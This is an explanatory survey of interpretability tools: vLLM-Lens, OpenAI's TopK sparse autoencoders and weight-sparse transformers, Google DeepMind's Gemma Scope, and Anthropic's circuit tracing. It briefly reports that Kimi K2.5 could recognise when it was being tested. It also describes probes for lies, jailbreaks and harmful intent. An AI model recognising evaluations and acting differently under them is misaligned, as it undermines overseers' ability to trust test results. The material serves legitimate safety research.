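Some safety questions seem to need the largest models. The developers of vLLM-Lens point to 2026 work by Read and colleagues, who found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, could recognise when it was being tested, but didn't find this ability in smaller models. Existing tools couldn't load models as large as Kimi K2.5, or ran them too slowly to be useful.

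The UK AI Security Institute has plenty of computing power of its own, so it needed faster software more than a shared server. *vLLM-lens*, whose page lists Alan Cooney as the developer, is a plug-in for vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve language models quickly. vLLM gets much of its speed by processing tokens from many requests in a single run of the model. The plug-in tracks which tokens belong to which request, so it can save or change one request's activations without affecting the others.

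The developers tested the tools by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's activations. vLLM-Lens was about 8 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code, 11 times as fast as nnsight's own vLLM version and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers acknowledge that they ran the test on the cluster for which they had tuned their tool. They also tried an unreleased version of nnsight, which matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. nnsight has had several releases since the version in the main test, so the elevenfold gap is probably out of date.

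More importantly, vLLM-Lens works on very large models. On four machines with four H100s each, it ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) over 371 dialogues with Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. It is less flexible, though, because it reaches only the residual stream, and its developers refer people who need more to nnsight or TransformerLens. IBM Research released a similar plug-in, *vLLM Hook*, in 2026.

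### Closed models stay out of reach

None of these tools works on Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, because all of them need the weights. NDIF can host only models whose developers have released the weights, and users still need the developer's permission for models with restricted downloads.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could feasibly offer the same kind of access themselves, and encourage them to do so. Researchers would send their experiments to a server run by the company, which would keep the weights private. NDIF still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services without such access.

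A company might still object to this kind of access even if its weights stayed secret. Activations reveal much more about a model than its answers do, and competitors could apply for access too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could use access to a model's internals to find and exploit its weaknesses. A company could limit what researchers may read or save, but each limit would rule out some experiments.

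## OpenAI's sparse autoencoders and other interpretability releases

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders read GPT-4's activations, but its own researchers have studied them and published their methods. The tools they released, all built by OpenAI staff, run on GPT-2 or on small models that OpenAI trained for the purpose.

### Neuron explanations and the Transformer Debugger

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to work out what single neurons respond to. Their method has three steps:

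1. GPT-4 sees some texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and a text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program scores the explanation by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

OpenAI released the code, a viewer, and scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. It added GPT-2 Small in July 2023. The scoring is lenient towards overly broad explanations. Bills and colleagues found a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored well.

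The data also had a small error. *Automated interpretability* (2023), the page that accompanies OpenAI's code, reports that the team ran GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GELU, the function that determines each neuron's output. In GPT-2 Small, the typical activation was off by 0.009, and one in a hundred was off by 0.084 or more. The error was easy to miss because the model's behaviour hardly changed.

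OpenAI then released the Transformer Debugger in March 2024 (*transformer-debugger*, 2024). It lets users investigate, without writing code, why a small model chose one token over another. It finds the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed most to the choice, shows automatically generated explanations of them, and traces the connections between them. Users can also switch a component off and see what changes. OpenAI's demonstration videos use the "John and Mary" task on GPT-2 Small. The program shares some functions with TransformerLens, but OpenAI built it around GPT-2 models only.

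### The TopK rule

OpenAI's main contribution to sparse autoencoders came in June 2024. With a basic SAE, researchers control the number of active features indirectly, through the constant $\lambda$ in the sparsity penalty. They choose a value, train the SAE, count the active features and often have to try again. The penalty also makes the SAE understate its features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active features instead:

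$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced this rule in 2013 for other kinds of data. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ starts as a typical activation, so the features only have to describe how $x$ differs from it.

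For example, when $x = (3, 4, 1)$ and the offset was zero, the encoder of the toy SAE from the first section gave −1 for "French", −2 for "place name", 1 for "inside brackets" and 5 for "French place name".

| $k$ | Entries that stay | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 1 | (3, 4, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | 5 and 1 | (3, 4, 1) | 0 |

With $k = 3$, the third-largest entry is −1, but OpenAI's code also sets negative entries to zero. This rarely matters in a real SAE, where the $k$ largest entries are almost always positive. With $k = 2$, training no longer pushes the 5 down to 4.8, as it did under the penalty, because that would only add error.

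TopK also removes weak activations. If the four entries were 5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, a basic SAE would keep them all, while TopK with $k = 2$ would keep only the first two. This seems to make features easier to describe. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues generated simple explanations based on short token patterns. These explanations covered over 1.5 times as many of a feature's activations with TopK as with a basic SAE, and were only slightly less precise. For a given number of active features, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than a basic SAE, and the difference grew with the size of the dictionary.

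One drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated its context. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. An SAE trained with one value of $k$ also does badly if the user later switches to a much larger value.

### Reviving dead features

Large SAEs tend to have many dead features, which Gao and colleagues define as features that haven't been active for 10 million tokens. A feature outside the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no training signal. In one test with 2 million features on GPT-2 Small, up to 90 per cent died without countermeasures. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million stayed alive.

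OpenAI's remedy has two parts. First, each feature's encoder row starts out pointing in the same direction as its decoder column, so the feature initially responds to the same direction that it writes. Second, training gives dead features a task of their own. The program takes the error that the live features leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the dead features with the highest entries (usually 512 of them) to reconstruct it as $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

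$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually at 1/32. In the toy example with $k = 1$, the error is $(0, 0, 1)$. If "inside brackets" were dead, the extra term would reward it for reproducing exactly that, and it might then grow strong enough to enter the top $k$ on other texts.

The extra term adds about 10 per cent to the computation. Only 7 per cent of the 16 million features in the largest SAE were dead. The remedy matters most at that scale, because the team's smaller SAEs of other designs had few dead features anyway.

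### Scaling up to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs improve predictably with size, as language models do. They trained a series on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model, and fitted this curve:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

$C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. $L$ is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. At $C = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives an $L$ of about 0.24. Ten times more compute would shrink the second term by about 18 per cent, but the constant 0.09 would not change. The team suggests that part of each activation may be unstructured noise that features cannot capture.

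A predictable curve helps researchers plan a large training run, but lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better features. A larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier even if its features mean nothing. With infinitely many features, an SAE could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct each perfectly with $k = 1$. The team therefore tested the features in other ways. For example, it checked whether any single feature could do one of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests too.

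The largest SAE learned 16 million features from 40 billion tokens. To test how much of GPT-4 it captured, the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, but even a poor SAE scores well on it because the baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins the model. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing needed to train a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructions. This was 10 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-4.

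OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Many of the 16 million features OpenAI extracted from GPT‑4 had no clear meaning. Those that did included one for phrases about people or things being flawed.

### What OpenAI published and what it released

The paper describes SAEs for both GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, but OpenAI released the weights only for the GPT-2 Small SAEs. These cover several points in every layer, with dictionaries of about 32,000 or 128,000 features. OpenAI also released its training code and a website where anyone can look up features from both models and read texts that activate them.

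Those weights would be of little use without GPT-4's activations, which the encoder takes as input. Researchers could compare the directions of the features with one another, but they couldn't find out which features are active on a new prompt, or change one and see how the answer changes. The weights would also reveal the width of GPT-4's residual stream, and OpenAI kept such details out of its technical report on the model.

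The method has therefore been more useful to outsiders than the trained SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the rule so that the limit applies to a whole batch of tokens. For example, with $k = 2$, one token might have entries 5, 3 and 2, and another 4, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps two for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. This change deals with the main drawback of TopK. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK, and did about as well as JumpReLU, a rival rule from Google DeepMind.

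Researchers have also used TopK in transcoders. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that circuit-tracer could now load a set of TopK transcoders trained by Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta.

### Little upkeep after release

OpenAI changed the code for these three projects very little once it was public, according to records of the repositories from spring 2025.

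| Project | Released | Last change on record | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations | May 2023 | 6 March 2024 | April 2025 |
| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | 4 June 2024 | April 2025 |
| TopK SAEs | June 2024 | 19 July 2024 | March 2025 |

SourcePulse's *transformer-debugger by openai*, an undated index page, lists the Transformer Debugger as inactive, with its last change a year earlier, and TransformerLens as updated the day before. The debugger is still popular as measured by stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub). The page gives it about 4,100 and TransformerLens about 3,000.

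Staff departures may be part of the reason. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team behind the 2024 releases, had left by the time the SAE paper came out. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call the OpenAI interpretability team "departed but not forgotten" in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, but Leo Gao and Dan Mossing stayed and worked on the next release.

Trained SAEs need less upkeep than software because GPT-2 doesn't change, but people still need working code to use them. The example code in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) gets activations through TransformerLens' HookedTransformer, so it will need rewriting once Larson removes that component. People can also browse the features on Neuronpedia, which still listed OpenAI's set in November 2026.

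### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers use SAEs to interpret a model after it has been trained. In November 2025 OpenAI tried to train models that were easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero.

After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −1.3, and half could stay, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.3. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it becomes useful. Training starts with all the weights and tightens the limit gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.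 The models also use a version of TopK that keeps a quarter of the activations at each point.

In an ordinary model, each neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, which has 2,048 numbers in most of these models. In the sparse models, each neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Spreading one concept across many neurons takes many connections, so training favours models that keep each concept in a few places. A researcher can then follow the connections one by one.

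One of the tasks was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any quotation mark. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the model's choice.

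This circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. It still does the task almost perfectly when everything else in the model is frozen at its average value. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

A circuit for counting brackets was a better test because the team used it to predict a mistake. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

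Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so no one is likely to build a frontier model this way. The team hopes to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. It has also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark.

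### What outsiders did with the sparse models

OpenAI released the weights of all the sparse models in the paper, along with the circuits and code to view them. This time, outsiders can run the same models to check the paper's findings directly.

Drori wrote a fuller version of the code as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme (*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, 2026). It adds the bridges and the pruning method, which finds a circuit by removing as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on a task. Drori also trained new sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller, though the advantage was slight on one of three tasks.

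The pruning method was less reliable. Drori used it to search for a circuit that completes sentences with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a task that makes no sense in English. It found one with about 30 parts that was over 95 per cent accurate. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

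In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right.

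These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI had set them to their average values. Drori thinks OpenAI's choice may give more faithful circuits. This criticism applies less to the bracket finding because the team confirmed its prediction on the full model.

Neuronpedia and OpenAI released a visualiser for one of the models in April 2026. It covers only the MLP neurons and their links to the residual stream. Neuronpedia's usual method of labelling features gave vague labels such as "snippets of code", so its team wrote a new method for Python. Lin and colleagues warn researchers to be careful with the release because nobody has fully validated it.

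Weightpedia, an independent website, covers single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, its creators, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short Python function to predict where the weight matters, such as after a quotation mark. To test the function on new text, they restore the weight only where the function applies. The function passes if this undoes at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than 25 per cent, and the function applies to no more than half of all tokens.

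| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the share of weights that passed the test about sixfold in that pair, but even in OpenAI's model, 85 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights failed. A weight that passes is only partly explained, because the function predicts where the weight matters but not what it does there.

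## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind trained its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, so anyone can download the model and the SAEs and run them together. OpenAI, by contrast, did not release its SAEs for GPT-4. Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first set, Gemma Scope, on 31 July 2024. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025.

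### The first release

Earlier SAEs for modern language models mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer. To follow a computation through a whole model, researchers need SAEs at every layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream.

| Model | Layers covered | Features per SAE |
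|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | 16,000 and 65,000, with up to 1 million at a few layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | 16,000 and 131,000, with up to 1 million at a few layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46, residual stream only | 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 3 of 42, residual stream only | 16,000 and 131,000 |

The two smaller models account for nearly all of the main release. They have 68 layers between them, and the team trained SAEs of two sizes at three places in each layer, which makes 408 SAEs. It trained several versions of each with different numbers of active features, bringing the total to over 2,000. It also trained one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B. The licence lets anyone reuse the weights if they credit the source.

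### JumpReLU

The SAEs in Gemma Scope use a rule called JumpReLU, which Benjamin Erichson and colleagues proposed in 2019 to protect neural networks against inputs designed to fool them. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues built it into SAEs and found a way to train them. The rule addresses a common fault of basic SAEs. The encoder often gives a feature a small positive value on text unrelated to its concept, and ReLU keeps every positive value. Lowering the feature's offset removes these false positives but also shrinks the feature's value where the concept is present.

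JumpReLU instead gives each feature $i$ its own threshold $\theta_i$. If $a_i$ is the value from the encoder, the entry in the code is

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature gets encoder values of 5 and 1.2 on two texts that contain its concept, and 0.8 on one that doesn't.

| Rule | Strong match (5) | Weak match (1.2) | False alarm (0.8) |
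|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| ReLU with the offset lowered by 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |

Training learns the thresholds along with the rest of the SAE. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. An entry of 5 costs no more than an entry of 1.2, so the SAE gains nothing by understating it. As a simple case, suppose the other features reconstruct everything else perfectly. Dropping an entry of size $a$ then adds $a^2$ to the squared error and saves $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, an entry of 0.8 is worth dropping, because it adds 0.64 and saves 1. An entry of 1.2 is worth keeping, because dropping it would add 1.44. The best threshold is therefore 1.

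A tiny change in a threshold usually makes no difference on any one text, so ordinary training doesn't show which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change, using the encoder values that fall just above or below the threshold.

Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token. It reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as accurately as TopK, and often slightly more so. However, a few JumpReLU features activate on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. In an SAE with 131,000 features, fewer than 80 (less than 0.06 per cent) were this active.

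### What the second release added

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at the same three places in every layer and transcoders for every MLP. An extra penalty on very frequent features removed every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

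Many of the transcoders have an added "skip" term:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of an MLP's computation is linear, such as rotating or rescaling its input. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can compute that part, so the features only need to describe the rest. Transcoders with the skip term were more accurate for the same number of active features.

The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers. A model may build up one concept over a few layers, and separate SAEs would then duplicate the feature for it. A crosscoder has a single dictionary for a group of layers. In Google's version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. Each Gemma 3 model has crosscoders for four layers, spaced from 25 to 85 per cent of the way through the model. The two smallest sizes also have cross-layer transcoders, which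 do the same for MLPs and cover every layer. The number of parameters in such a dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, which is probably why the larger models don't have cross-layer transcoders.

For the chat models, the team further trained the base models' SAEs on Gemma's own answers to real users' prompts. The team had trained the first release's chat SAEs only on ordinary text, so they may have missed features that matter mainly in conversation.

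### Matryoshka training

Most of the SAEs in the second release also use a form of Matryoshka training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues developed it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) to reduce feature absorption, which gets worse as dictionaries grow. They observed this in SAEs of several sizes trained on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature and the general feature no longer responded to that name.

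A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first $m$ features each time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1 \ldots m} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The earliest features have to work without the later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts. For example, the toy SAE from the first section has the features "French", "place name", "inside brackets" and "French place name", in that order, and the activation is $(3, 4, 1)$. Suppose training uses two nested dictionaries, one with the first three features and one with all four.

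| Code | Error with first three features | Error with all four | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 5) | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 4, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In an ordinary SAE with a penalty on the number of active features, the first code, in which "French" is inactive on a French place name, has the lower loss. Under Matryoshka training that code has an error of 25, so the second code has the lower loss unless $\lambda$ is above 25.

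Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but slightly less accurate reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that two training runs with the method may still find different features.

### Why a university could hardly repeat it

A university could train a single SAE of this kind. Lieberum and colleagues trained one with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, processing a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, the usual 8 billion tokens take about a day. The project was expensive because it involved training more than 2,000 SAEs and supplying the data they learn from.

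Activations take up far more space than text. In Gemma 2 9B, the residual stream at one token is 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, or about 14 KB. For 8 billion tokens, that is over 100 TB for one place in one layer. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations. The team saved them rather than rerunning Gemma each time because storing them for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. The disks also had to be fast, since training a single SAE for the 9B model required reading more than 1 GB per second.

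Training used over 20 per cent of the computing that went into GPT-3, or about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If a rented chip performs $10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, training would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. Storage could easily cost more, since 22,500 TB costs $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that making the second release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. Users download much less than 110 petabytes. Most of the stored data was probably activations, as in the first project, which stored about a fifth as much. The parameter count is the total across all the dictionaries. An SAE with 262,000 features for the 27B model has about 2.8 billion parameters, so it would take around 355 of them to reach a trillion.

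Storing 110 petabytes at the same cloud price would cost $2.2 million a month, about as much as the National Deep Inference Fabric's grant provides in an average year. A university could save a lot by training one layer at a time and deleting each layer's data afterwards. It would still need the chips and engineers for thousands of training runs, so covering a few well-chosen layers is more realistic.

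### What outsiders did with the releases

Some studies need the complete coverage. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used SAEs from every layer of Gemma 3 27B to test whether the labels that language models write for features still fit when a text's language, script or wording changes. The main analyses showed the same overall pattern on the 1B and 12B models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used Gemma Scope in *Steering LLMs?* to revisit a negative result about steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen topic. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had found in 2025 that SAEs did much worse on their steering test, AxBench, than asking the model to mention the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that this was partly because the features were poorly chosen and labelled. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag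 their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they fixed each feature at a high value while Gemma 2 9B followed everyday instructions. A language model scored the answers on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the topic.

On several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, did in AxBench, but worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because AxBench tested it on different topics. The Stack Exchange tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The study therefore shows that carefully selected features can steer well, but not that SAEs in general match fine-tuning. Most forums took less than 24 hours on one machine with H100 GPUs, because Google had already done the compute-intensive work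 of training the SAEs.

This help is limited to the models Google has covered. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. It also studied Gemma 4, but Google had released no SAEs for that model by May 2026, so the team had to train its own. As an example of what a small team can manage, one of the SAEs it made for Gemma 2 had 6,144 features and ran on a laptop GPU with 4 GB of memory.

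### The team's own negative results

By the time of the second release, Google DeepMind's team had become much less hopeful about SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, nearly all of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, reported on a practical test of SAEs. The task was to detect prompts with harmful intent, including jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's refusals.

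The team compared two kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version: a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation, and an SAE probe, which uses only a few features. They expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because having fewer inputs should make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set.

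The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than the one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

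The cause is unclear. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. Or the concept may be there, but the SAE did not learn a feature for it.

Other results from around the same time supported the same conclusion. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise a study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features from Gemma 2 9B did no better overall than those that used the model's activations directly, even with scarce or mislabelled data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the study, says that future SAEs might do better, but that this is no reason to think current ones are great.

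Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "unlikely to be a magic bullet" and made fundamental research on them a lower priority. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

### Why Google released a second suite anyway

Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs were worth keeping for exploration, especially when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the change in priorities and says the team still hopes the tools will be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues cite the quality of outside research using the first release and a surge of work using SAEs to trace how models reach their answers. They say they are now more interested in such uses than in new SAE designs.

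This position is consistent because a lab can stop trying to improve a method and still pay for a good version that others can use. The negative results also influenced what the lab released, since the team had developed the training on chat data and the penalty on frequent features during the same project.

Free SAEs make research with SAEs much easier, so outside researchers may keep choosing the method even though DeepMind, its largest supplier, has moved away from it and might not want them to. The release should have little effect on the use of alternatives such as linear probes, though, since these take little enough compute that researchers can train their own.

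### The case for SAEs as a tool for discovery

Peng and colleagues offer the best defence of SAEs. They argue that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model talk about baseball. In those cases, researchers can collect examples and train a probe, or just ask the model. An SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation.

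On this view, SAEs are more useful when researchers are looking for a concept they don't already know. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Other researchers compared two sizes of the same language model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, a difference few people would have thought to test for.

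Imperfect features can also be useful for discovery. A feature that misses some examples makes a poor detector, but it can still suggest an idea that researchers can then check without the SAE. For example, while looking through SAE features, Smith and colleagues noticed that one for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning to detect them. They corrected the data, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too.

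Even here, SAEs aren't always necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts on which an ordinary linear probe was most active. Peng and colleagues also accept that some researchers may consider known concepts more important. Much AI safety work, such as monitoring a model for deception or requests for weapons, involves known concepts. Discovery matters more in an audit, where the aim is to find problems nobody has thought of.

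SAEs can also miss many of a model's features, which limits their use in audits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. SAEs may do better or worse on real activations. But if they miss even a modest share of a model's concepts, an auditor can use them to find a problem but not to rule one out.

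## Anthropic's circuit-tracing method and the circuit-tracer library

Gemma Scope's transcoders are also useful for circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to its next token on one prompt. Anthropic developed it on its own models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. In May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, a library that produces these graphs for open-weight models.

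### Cross-layer transcoders

The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, so that the graph can show features instead of neurons. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

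$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activities of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the output of that layer's MLP.

The CLT shortens the graphs because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT needed only features in layer 1. But the model itself may go through those seven steps, in which case the shorter graph hides them.

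A CLT is also much larger. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 351 sets of decoder weights instead of 26. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for this model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours. At $3 an hour, these would cost roughly $630 and $11,500. A university could afford either, although failed runs and storage would cost extra. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens.

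### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's output gives a "replacement model", which is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer research model, using prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models predicted the same token half the time.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that it gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's imitation of it. They also hold the attention patterns (how much attention each token pays to earlier ones) and the rescaling factors fixed at their values in the original model.

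With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a single number:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

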